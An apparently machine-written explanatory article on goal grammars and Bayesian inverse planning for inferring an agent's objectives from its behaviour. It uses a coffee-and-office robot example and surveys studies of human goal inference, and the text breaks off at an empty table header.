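# Goal grammars and program induction: listing the objectives an agent might have

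## Candidate goals and how they are inferred from behaviour

A goal grammar is a finite set of basic statements, with rules for combining them, that defines every goal an observer can consider when inferring what an agent is trying to do. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program, and the observer sees only its actions. Many goals have parts and an order, such as fetching a coffee and then carrying it to a colleague without breaking anything on the way. A grammar builds descriptions of such goals from a few simple pieces. Finding the description that best fits the behaviour is a form of program induction, the search for a program that accounts for a set of examples. Here the program is the goal and the examples are the agent's actions.

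### Agents, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after the agent acts, the probability of each starting state, a reward function and a discount rate. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

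The reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes. The agent's goal is to collect a high total, called the return, in which later rewards count for less: G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions.

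Researchers often test these ideas on toy office maps. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses one as its running example, in which a robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains coffee machines, an office, mail and some decorations that break when the robot steps on them. A simpler version, with one coffee machine and no mail, is enough to show most of the problems of goal inference. Its state is the robot's square. It uses three atoms, which are basic true-or-false statements about a state: c (the robot is at the coffee machine), o (it is in the office) and d (it is stepping on a decoration). A labelling function specifies which atoms are true in each state. The robot's intended goal is to visit the coffee machine, then the office, and never step on a decoration.

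The observer's evidence is one short trip, taken from a worked example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). The robot starts one square to the right of the machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and then moves down twice into the office. Replacing each square with the set of atoms true there gives the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}.

A standard reward function, which depends only on the robot's present position, cannot express even this small task. Entering the office completes the task only if the robot has already been to the machine, but its position is the same either way. Rewards that depend on the past are called non-Markovian, and they are a large part of why researchers looked for richer ways to write goals down.

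### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward function the agent is pursuing. In the classic treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had two uses in mind. A machine could learn a skill from an expert's example, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that many reward functions make any observed policy optimal.

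The all-zero reward is the simplest reward consistent with the observed behaviour. It gives every policy the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the all-zero reward but, as Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Ng and Russell therefore used a heuristic to choose among the remaining rewards. They looked for the reward that maximises the margin between the best and next-best actions, summed across states, minus a penalty for large reward values. This gives a definite answer, but the agent's real reward may not be the one with the widest margin.

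Other ambiguities are less silly than the zero reward. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does a transformation called potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the extra terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. For the office robot, an observer could choose potentials that rise towards the coffee machine. The robot would then get a positive reward for each step closer and a negative reward for most steps away. This would look like a fondness for approaching coffee machines, but it would produce exactly the same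 optimal behaviour as the original reward.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. In the formal treatment by Skalse and colleagues, no amount of data can separate two reward functions that would generate identical data, but the ambiguity is harmless if both lead to the same answer to the observer's question. It was harmless for Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because they wanted a machine to perform about as well as an expert, and their algorithm achieves that even though it may never recover the expert's reward. Predicting the agent in a new environment is harder, because rewards that imply the same behaviour in the old environment can recommend different actions in the new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward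 Centroids*, start from this problem and call the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour the feasible set.

Better assumptions or better data can shrink the set of candidate goals. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) dispute the common impression that the problem is always hopeless. They use the "maximum entropy" model, in which an agent values some randomness in its own actions as well as reward. If its reward were constant, such an agent would favour one action over another only to keep its options varied, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against a constant reward. They proved that when the environment has no randomness and a fixed starting state, the observer can recover the reward of every possible trajectory up to an added constant. The result can fail in a random environment. For example, if every action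 sends the agent to a random state, an agent that values one state behaves just like an agent that values none.

More varied data also helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows for a similar model that observing an agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant. This condition is demanding because the observer must know that the reward stayed the same while the environment changed.

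### Rival goals for the office robot

The same problem arises when the observer writes goals as statements about c, o and d. The trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} satisfies the intended goal, but it also satisfies many others, a few of which are listed below. A trace that satisfies a goal is weak evidence that the robot was pursuing it, so the table also shows whether a robot pursuing that goal efficiently would have made this trip.

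| Candidate goal | Would an efficient robot make this trip? | What would separate it from the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, then office, no decorations (intended) | Yes. Four moves is the shortest way. | – |
| Both places in any order, no decorations | Yes. Going to the office first takes five moves. | A start on the far side of the office |
| Machine, then office, decorations ignored | Yes. No decoration lay on the short route. | A decoration on the short route |
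| Machine, then office, then stay there | Yes, as far as the recording goes. | A longer recording |
| Office only | No. Two moves straight down would do. | This trip already does |
| No decorations, and nothing else | Only by chance. Standing still would do as well. | This trip makes it unlikely |

The last two rows show what the actions add. A robot that only wanted the office had no reason to step sideways first, so the detour is evidence against that goal even though the robot did end up in the office. Inverse planning turns this intuition into probabilities by scoring each candidate goal on how probable the observed actions would be for an agent planning towards it. It cannot separate the goals in the first four rows, because all four lead to the same moves on this map, and telling them apart would require a different map or a longer recording.

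*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) reports an experiment with the same structure, set underwater. A robot had to avoid coral reefs and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. From 1,000 sample traces, the algorithm learned a probabilistic automaton, a finite-state machine with a probability on each transition. The learned automaton had the same structure as the true one, and its probabilities were within 0.02 of the true values. On the original map, the robot that planned with it went to the shipwreck first. When the experimenters moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the robot visited the fish first, as the goal allowed. Someone who had watched only the first trip could reasonably have inferred the goal "shipwreck, then fish" and been wrong about the second trip. The learner avoided this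 mistake partly because its traces came from the true automaton and so contained both orders, but a real observer rarely gets so many representative examples.

### Proposing goals and choosing among them

Goal inference involves producing candidate goals and choosing among them in light of the observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that psychologists have long studied both, while computer models of how people infer goals have concentrated on choosing. Those models typically start from a small, fixed set of goals supplied by the modeller and compute the relative probability of each.

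The first way to produce candidates is to write a list by hand. In Block Words, a game in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks, earlier studies supplied a list of 5 to 20 words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead told participants that the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. A hand-written list is easy to search, and every entry makes sense. For the office robot, it might contain "machine", "office" and "machine then office". But whoever writes the list has to think of each goal beforehand, and someone who never considered "both in any order" can't discover that it fits just as well.

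A second way is to fix some measurable features and count every weighted sum of them as a candidate. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for a robot arm that moves cups. The cost of a movement is θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃, where the features Φ measure speed, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop, and the weights θ set how much each one matters. There are infinitely many candidates, and they vary continuously, which suits trade-offs such as "a bit slower but further from the laptop". The form handles order poorly. If the office robot earns some weight for each step on which c is true and some for each step on which o is true, it earns the office weight whether or not it has been to the machine. A designer could add a feature for "reached the machine before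 the office", but that would amount to writing the goal by hand.

A fitted reward can also fail to enforce a constraint. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) took demonstrations of an agent that had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. They fitted a reward to features that marked lava tiles, recharging tiles and whether the agent was wet. In one of their layouts, the path with the highest discounted sum of that reward ran through the lava. The task forbade touching lava, but the fitted reward only penalised it, so reward from the rest of a path could outweigh the penalty.

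The third way to list candidate goals is to write a grammar. The author supplies atoms and rules for combining them, such as "and", "not" and "then", and every legal combination becomes a candidate. With c, o and d as atoms, the same few rules generate the intended goal and its closest rivals in the table, including ones the author never had in mind. The rules also generate a great many redundant or pointless expressions, so the observer needs a way to search the candidates and a reason to prefer one over another.

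*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that people's goals do have this combinatorial character. The researchers asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small formal language with predicates such as "in" and "on" and temporal terms such as "until" and "then". Ignoring which object filled each slot, they found 126 distinct structures in the games. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, but 63 appeared exactly once. A list of popular goals would miss most of these rare structures, whereas a language made of the right parts can express them. The result favours grammars a little more than an independent test would, because the researchers designed the language to describe these same games. They also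 accept that the translation probably lost something.

However the candidate goals are generated, inference can only rank the ones that were proposed. Bobu and colleagues show what happens when the true goal is missing. They generated a perfect demonstration of moving a cup while keeping it away from the person's body, and gave it to a robot whose three features were speed, table and laptop, none of which measures distance to a person. A Bayesian observer that assumed one of its candidates was correct would have treated the movement as evidence about tables and laptops. Their method also estimates how well any candidate explains the movement. It gave almost equal probability to every weighting of the features and had the lowest available confidence in all of them. The robot could therefore detect that something was wrong, but it could not infer "keep the cup away from me", and more demonstrations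 of the same kind would not have helped.

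## What a goal grammar is and how many goals it generates

A goal grammar has four parts: atoms, operators that combine them, formation rules that fix which combinations are legal, and a meaning for every legal combination. For the office robot the atoms are c (at the coffee machine), o (in the office) and d (stepping on a decoration). The operators come from LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences of events. The formation rules fit on one line:

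φ ::= c | o | d | ¬φ | F φ | G φ | X φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ U φ

A goal expression φ is an atom, one of four operators followed by a shorter expression, or two shorter expressions joined by one of three operators. Because φ appears on both sides of the rules, the rules apply to their own output, so ten options generate infinitely many expressions. The grammar allows "F(c ∧ o)" but not "F ∧ o".

The meaning of an expression depends on the step of the trace at which an observer evaluates it:

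| Expression | True at a given step when |
|---|---|
| c, o or d | the labelling function makes that atom true at this step |
| ¬φ ("not") | φ is false at this step |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and"), φ ∨ ψ ("or") | both are true at this step; at least one is |
| X φ ("next") | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step |
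| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

The value at the opening step is the value for the whole trace, so every expression is a function from traces to true or false. The robot's intended goal, to visit the machine, then the office, and never step on a decoration, is

F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d

On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, F o is true at all five steps because the robot reaches the office at the end. The atom c is true only at the second step, so c ∧ F o is true only there. F(c ∧ F o) is therefore true at the start. The robot never touches a decoration, so G ¬d is also true. If the robot had gone to the office first and finished at the machine, F o would be false when c became true, so the whole expression would be false.

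A grammar can also assign numbers instead of truth values. The simplest way is to give a score of 1 if the expression is true and 0 if it is false, but a grammar may include arithmetic too, such as ten points for every delivery minus one for every broken decoration.

Unlike a list of weighted features, which has a fixed length, a goal built from a grammar can have any number of parts. The grammar expresses order by nesting one part inside another, such as "eventually the office" inside "at the machine, and".

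A free-text description such as "get my colleague a coffee without making a mess" is more flexible still, but no fixed rule determines which trips satisfy it, and two readers may disagree about whether one scuffed vase counts as a mess. When Davidson and colleagues turned people's written descriptions of invented games into formal programs, they left out six games because the descriptions were unclear or incomplete.

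### Counting the candidates

The size of an expression is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, counting every atom and every operator. The robot's intended goal contains three atoms and six operators, so its size is 9.

Let aₙ be the number of expressions of size n. The three atoms give a₁ = 3. A larger expression has an operator at the top. If that is one of the four operators that take a single argument, the rest is any expression of size n − 1. If it is one of the three that take two arguments, the remaining n − 1 nodes divide between a left part and a right part. Adding up the possibilities gives

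aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ + 3(a₁aₙ₋₂ + a₂aₙ₋₃ + … + aₙ₋₂a₁)

The grammar generates 75 expressions of size 3, of which 4 × 12 = 48 have a one-argument operator on top and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 join two atoms.

| Size | Expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 516 |
| 5 | 3,846 |
| 6 | 30,072 |
| 7 | 243,543 |
| 8 | 2,024,580 |
| 9 | 17,176,746 |

An observer who lists candidates in order of size therefore goes through about 2.3 million shorter expressions before reaching those the size of the robot's goal. Many are equivalent to one another, such as c ∧ o and o ∧ c, and others are goals nobody would have, such as G d, which means always stepping on a decoration.

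With k atoms, u one-argument operators and b two-argument operators, the number of goals eventually multiplies by u + 2√(bk) for each extra node. For this grammar, the factor is 4 + 2√9 = 10. Going from three atoms to twelve would raise it to 16, so a larger vocabulary makes long goals much harder to reach by listing.

Stricter formation rules shrink the list. Suppose the author allows only goals of the form "visit these places in this order, each at most once", with or without "and avoid decorations". The five possible sequences (no places, machine, office, machine then office, office then machine), each with or without the decorations clause, give ten candidates. These include the intended goal but not "visit both places in any order", one of the rivals that fit the robot's trip equally well.

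### Why short goals start ahead

An observer who compares goals by Bayes' rule needs a prior, the probability of each goal before seeing any behaviour. A grammar can supply one automatically. Suppose someone builds an expression at random, choosing each of the ten options with probability 1/10 wherever the rules call for a φ. An expression of size n takes n choices, so its probability is 10⁻ⁿ. Each choice calls for (4 × 1 + 3 × 2)/10 = 1 further φ on average, which is the largest average at which the process still finishes with probability 1. The probabilities of the infinitely many expressions therefore add up to 1.

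| Goal | Expression | Size | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office only | F o | 2 | 10⁻² |
| No decorations, and nothing else | G ¬d | 3 | 10⁻³ |
| Machine, then office, decorations ignored | F(c ∧ F o) | 5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Machine, then office, no decorations (intended) | F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d | 9 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Both places in any order, no decorations | (F c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d | 9 | 10⁻⁹ |

A penalty on description length gives the same prior. Writing down one of ten symbols takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the intended goal takes about 30 bits, and a prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus the number of bits is again 10⁻ⁿ. The penalty must be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of expressions, which is almost tenfold with each node. If the prior falls by less than a factor of ten per node, its total is infinite, and long expressions outweigh short ones unless the author caps the size.

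The office robot's trip fits the intended goal and the same goal with decorations ignored equally well, so the inference depends on the prior, which favours a robot that doesn't care about decorations by 10,000 to 1. If a careless robot would walk around a decoration one time in ten and a careful robot always would, seeing four such detours would bring the odds back to even. The intended goal and "both places in any order" use the same symbols, so the prior doesn't help to choose between them.

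The rules can have different probabilities. An author who expects many goals to include something to avoid can make G and ¬ more likely, or fit the probabilities to a collection of known goals.

This way of combining a grammar with Bayes' rule comes from research on how people learn categories. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of a "language of thought", in which the mind builds complex thoughts out of simple ones, much as a speaker builds sentences from words. The paper's grammar generates rules for sorting objects by their features, such as "(feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 0) or (feature 2 is 0 and feature 4 is 0)". Each rule maps an object to true or false. If the rules take traces instead of objects, the same construction gives a goal grammar.

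Goodman and colleagues averaged over all possible probabilities for the formation rules instead of fixing them. This still favors short rules. A rule that mentions one feature gets a prior tens of thousands of times higher than that of the four-feature rule just quoted. Averaging also favors rules that repeat a feature. Replacing feature 2 in the longer rule with a second mention of feature 1 raises its prior from 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

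The score of a rule is its prior times e^(−bQ), where Q is the number of examples it misclassifies and b sets how much each mistake lowers the score. In a standard test with nine labelled examples, "feature 1 is 0" gets seven right and the four-feature rule gets all nine. When b is 1, the short rule is one of the two most probable. When b is 6, the four-feature rule is the most probable. The model's predictions matched people's average judgements closely (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). Some rival models did about as well, but they needed at least four adjustable parameters, while this one needed only b.

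Goodman and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which 47 students saw five to eight drawings of "amoebas" that varied in seven two-valued features, then classified all 128 possible amoebas. Rules that used only one or two features best explained most of the students' answers. This supports the idea that people prefer short descriptions when they learn categories, though it is not direct evidence about the goals people pursue.

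The length of a goal also depends on the vocabulary. Goodman and colleagues point out that a simple rule about two measurements can become complicated when someone describes the same objects by the sum and difference of those measurements. If the office grammar had a single atom for "coffee delivered, nothing broken", the robot's whole goal would have size 2.

### A grammar for games that people invented

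The most thorough attempt to build a grammar around goals that people set themselves is a study of invented games that Davidson and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each participant described a game and how to score it, and could try it out and revise it. One participant's game gave a point each time the player threw a ball against a wall and then caught or touched it. Another gave ten points for each stack of five kinds of block in a set order.

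The program for each game has two compulsory sections. "Preferences" describe what the player should bring about, and scoring rules turn those achievements into points. A program may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. A preference either describes the final state or uses the operator "then" to describe a run of consecutive states. Inside "then", "once" requires a condition at one state, and "hold" requires it at every state until the next condition begins. Throwing a ball into a bin looks like this in outline:

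- once: the player holds the ball
- hold: the player is not holding the ball, and the ball is moving
- once: the ball is not moving, and it is in the bin

If h means "the player holds the ball", m means "the ball is moving" and b means "the ball is in the bin", the preference in the office grammar's notation is F(h ∧ X((¬h ∧ m) U (¬m ∧ b))), which has size 13. The office grammar also has three atoms, and it generates about 100 billion expressions of that size. The real language is larger still, because its programs can refer to "some ball" or "every block", and its scoring rules can count successes, count each object only once, and do arithmetic on the totals.

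An interpreter runs a program on a recording of someone playing and returns a score, so each program is a function from trajectories to numbers. Davidson and colleagues had asked participants to play the games they proposed, so they could use the interpreter to check their translations of those games into programs. Of the 98 participants, 56 had satisfied every part of their own translated game, and 86 had satisfied at least one part. Some of the others may have tried and failed, so the check does not show how many translations were wrong, but it suggests that most captured something the player meant.

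#### Scoring and searching for human-like games

The next step was to generate new games that people might plausibly have invented. Davidson and colleagues first learned a score for human-likeness, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) lists 89 measurable properties of a game g and θ holds their weights. To find the weights, they made damaged copies of the real games. They deleted a random branch of a game's syntax tree and grew a new one from the grammar, a technique that they took from Goodman and colleagues. With 1,024 damaged copies of each game, they had 100,352 in all. Training then adjusted the weights to minimise

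−log [ exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σₖ exp f(gₖ⁻)) ]

for each real game g⁺ and its comparison set of damaged games gₖ⁻. The loss is small when the real game scores well above the damaged ones. Among the most heavily weighted properties were how closely the sequence of symbols resembled real games and what share of the conditions in the game some participant had ever achieved in play. A ball on the desk passes that second test, and a bed on the desk does not.

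They then searched for high-scoring programs with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides the search space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. They used 2,000 cells, defined by the number and type of preferences in a game and whether the game needed setting up. The search started from random programs rather than the participants' games. At each step it altered a stored program, sometimes by swapping branches with another one, and kept the result if its cell was empty or it scored higher than the program already there.

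Every cell was full after about 6.1 million candidates. Of the 2,000 stored games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly 1,000 scored higher than the median human game.

For comparison, Davidson and colleagues drew the same number of programs straight from the grammar, with rule probabilities fitted to the human games. These filled only 251 cells. Just 11 of the 6,144,000 programs passed a basic coherence check that all 98 human games pass. The check requires, for example, that a program use every variable it defines and contain no redundant logic. The grammar fills in each branch independently, so nothing ensures that the ball the player throws is the one that must land in the bin, or that the goals a game defines are the ones it scores. Rule probabilities are thus a convenient prior but a poor model of the goals people have. The learned score does better because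 it takes the whole program into account.

The learned score has no explicit penalty for length, yet simple throwing games scored highest. Davidson and colleagues suggest this is because longer programs have more places to go wrong and because throwing games were the most common kind in their data. Using the score as a prior would therefore bias an observer towards typical goals as well as short ones.

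#### How people rated the games

One hundred new participants rated games on five-point scales without knowing where they came from. Each saw three games by people, three generated games from the same cells as those, and three generated games from cells that contained no human game. All of them went through the same automatic translation into English. The average ratings on four of the seven questions were:

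| Question | People's games | Generated, same cells | Generated, cells with no human game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

People's games and generated games from the same cells showed no statistically significant difference on any of the seven questions. The generated games weren't simply copies, either. Of the recorded play sessions that fulfilled some part of a human game or its generated partner, on average only about a third fulfilled part of both.

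This result is weaker than it looks because the raters agreed very little (0.15 on human-likeness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and ratings that noisy can easily hide a real difference. The human games also occupy just 47 of the 2,000 cells. Outside those cells the generated games were clearly worse, even after the researchers dropped the ten lowest-scoring ones from the comparison. Some combined parts that made little sense together. One, for example, awarded points for stacking blocks and deducted them for landing golf balls in a bin. The grammar and the learned score work well near the examples they came from and less well elsewhere, which is a drawback for an observer trying to recognise an unfamiliar goal.

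Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as the prior in Bayesian goal inference. The learned score f(g) is not a probability, but exp f(g) can serve as a relative weight, and comparing two goals requires only the ratio of their weights. They do not test this proposal in the 2025 article. Its successor, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), studies goal inference.

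## Scoring goals by how well they explain an agent's actions

The length prior ranks goals before the observer sees any behaviour. Inverse planning then revises that ranking by how probable the agent's actions are under each goal.

### From a goal to the probability of an action

The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each goal g a prior probability P(g). A grammar can supply it, or the observer can treat every goal on a list as equally probable.
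2. Use a planner to compute the cost-to-go C(s, a, g), which is the cost of the cheapest way to finish g after taking action a in state s.
3. Turn the costs into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax: P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(s, a′, g)), where the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β is the rationality parameter.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the whole sequence of actions: P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

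Suppose an agent can move left or right. Moving left leaves a cost of 2 for goal A and 4 for goal B, and moving right does the reverse. With β = 1,

P(left | A) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88

P(left | B) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12

One step left therefore favours A by a factor of e², or about 7.4 to 1. If the agent faces the same costs again and takes a second step left, the combined factor is e⁴, or about 55 to 1. An observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely would then give A a probability of 0.98.

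The strength of the evidence depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of left under A | Odds for A after two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 55 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | about 3,000 to 1 |

An agent with β = 0 acts at random, so its actions carry no information about its goal. An agent with a high β almost always takes the most efficient action for its goal, so a single step that is inefficient for a candidate goal is strong evidence against it. An observer who sets β too high can rule out the true goal because the agent made one mistake.

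The office robot's trip shows how this evidence weighs against the length prior. Suppose the floor around the starting square is open in every direction. If the robot wants only the office, stepping left leaves three moves to go, and stepping down leaves one. If it wants the machine and then the office, stepping left leaves three moves and any other step leaves five. The step left is therefore e^(2β) times as probable under the longer goal. The remaining three moves favour neither goal, because once the robot has reached the machine, the shortest way to the office is best under both. With β = 1, the whole trip supports the longer goal by only 7.4 to 1, while the length prior favoured "office only" over "machine, then office, decorations ignored" by 1,000 to 1. The longer goal would become the more probable one after four such trips, or after a single trip by a robot with β = 4.

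Recent papers still use this rule. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies it to infer an agent's beliefs along with its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) combines it with ready-made planners that read PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses two values of β, one for how well a demonstrator chooses a strategy and one for how closely their movements follow the most efficient way to carry it out. This lets it model a person who picks a sensible route but walks it clumsily.

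### Comparing the method with people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. Participants watched animated dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, while the alien was still on its way, they rated how likely each of three marked places was to be its goal. In the second, they saw a whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched the same alien make up to four trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

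The researchers compared four models. Three used inverse planning and differed in the goals they allowed. The fourth was a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average ratings.

| Model | Judging during the trip | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
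| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths led clearly toward one goal. It failed on paths where the evidence was that the alien had not taken a particular route. In some mazes, the quickest way to one of the goals ran through a gap in a wall. When the alien walked around the wall instead, people rated that goal less likely, even when the alien's latest step was consistent with it. Inverse planning captures this because it compares the chosen route with the other available routes.

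In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2, where a lower β means noisier actions. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it could explain a detour only as noise. Considering too few possible goals therefore makes an agent look more careless than it is.

Baker and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to compare whole grammars of goals, by calculating how probable all the alien paths in an experiment were under each one. The grammar with changing goals explained the paths best in the first two experiments and the grammar with subgoals did in the third, which matches people's judgements. An observer can therefore use behaviour to choose between two grammars as well as between two goals within one grammar.

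These correlations measure agreement with people, not whether the inferred goals are correct. The researchers drew the paths themselves, and the three experiments had only 16, 16 and 23 participants. Still, the results show that a few assumptions about efficient action reproduce human judgements in simple mazes.

### Goals joined by "and", "or" and "then"

The goals in those mazes were places. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) treats a desire as any expression that a grammar can build by combining places with And, Or and Then. It takes this approach from Goodman and colleagues' work on concepts, including a prior that penalises longer expressions.

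A desire such as "coffee and milk, or just tea, and then a scone" has several solutions, so the planner can't treat it as one destination. The model first lists every ordered sequence of places that satisfies the desire, which the researchers call intentions. This desire has three:

- tea, then a scone
- coffee, milk, then a scone
- milk, coffee, then a scone

The agent chooses among intentions by a softmax rule that favours high reward and low travel cost, and then tries to carry out its choice efficiently. The probability of the actions is a sum over the intentions:

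P(actions | desire) = Σ P(actions | intention) × P(intention | desire)

This sum counts against desires that leave more options open. Suppose an agent visits A and then C, and the opposite order would have cost the same. The agent had only one intention available if it wanted "A then C", but two equally good ones if it wanted "A and C", in which case it would have chosen this order half the time. The trip is twice as probable under "A then C", and two identical trips are four times as probable. The two expressions have the same length, so the prior doesn't favour either one. People in the experiment also favoured the ordered desire, and favoured it more after seeing the trip twice.

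The same reasoning helps to separate "machine, then office" from visiting both places in any order. A perfectly efficient office robot would go to the machine first under either goal, because that route is one move shorter, so its trip could not separate them. A slightly random robot that didn't care about the order would sometimes go to the office first. With β = 1, it would go to the machine first 73 per cent of the time. Each machine-first trip therefore favours the ordered goal by 1.37 to 1, and ten of them would favour it by about 23 to 1.

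Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 people 19 drawings of an agent travelling to one, two or three places over one or two days. For each drawing, participants rated three possible desires from "definitely not" to "definitely". The model's probabilities correlated with the ratings at 0.92. A simpler model kept the grammar and the length prior but treated every desire that the actions satisfied as an equally good explanation, and its correlation was 0.80. The planner accounts for the difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.18.

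The three desires shown to people were always the model's own top three. The experiment could therefore test whether people ranked those three as the model did, but not whether they would have thought of a desire that the model ranked low. The researchers also dropped ten of the candidate two-day trials because the agent behaved inefficiently in them, so the study offers little evidence about how people interpret mistakes.

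### Agents that plan a little at a time

The main objection to the Boltzmann rule is that it models mistakes poorly. It treats every error as an independent slip, which is less probable the more it reduces the agent's expected reward. Real errors often come from a failure to think ahead, and one such failure can affect many steps in a row. Someone who leaves the house without keys may walk efficiently all the way to the bus stop before turning back. Under the Boltzmann rule, that walk is a long run of separate, improbable errors.

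A second difficulty is computational, because the observer needs a plan for every candidate goal and a grammar can generate millions of candidates. When a grammar joins two goals with "and", the observer generally can't combine their plans and has to plan for the new goal from scratch. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with a rat. The rat's best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one curves to one side, and its best route by way of a small pink one curves to the other. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones.

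Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, address both problems by changing the model of the agent. Their agent draws a random limit on how many states it can examine while planning. It searches outwards from its position, usually trying the states that seem to lie on the shortest route to the goal. When it reaches the limit, it heads for the last state it chose, even if that is far short of the goal. It plans again only when it reaches the end of this partial plan or something unexpected happens. The softmax rule now determines only which state the search examines next, and the agent follows its plan exactly. The agent can walk into a dead end if its search stopped too early to reveal it.

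Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers an agent's goal by keeping a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, so it doesn't have to work out the best action for every goal in every state. It then gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observed state and can replace those with little weight.

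The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which, unlike SIPS, computes a full Boltzmann policy for each goal. They also built an "oracle" version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that was given the test paths in advance, so it could concentrate its computation on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a path, and the average time per step. Some paths were efficient and others were not.

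| Task | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Oracle version |
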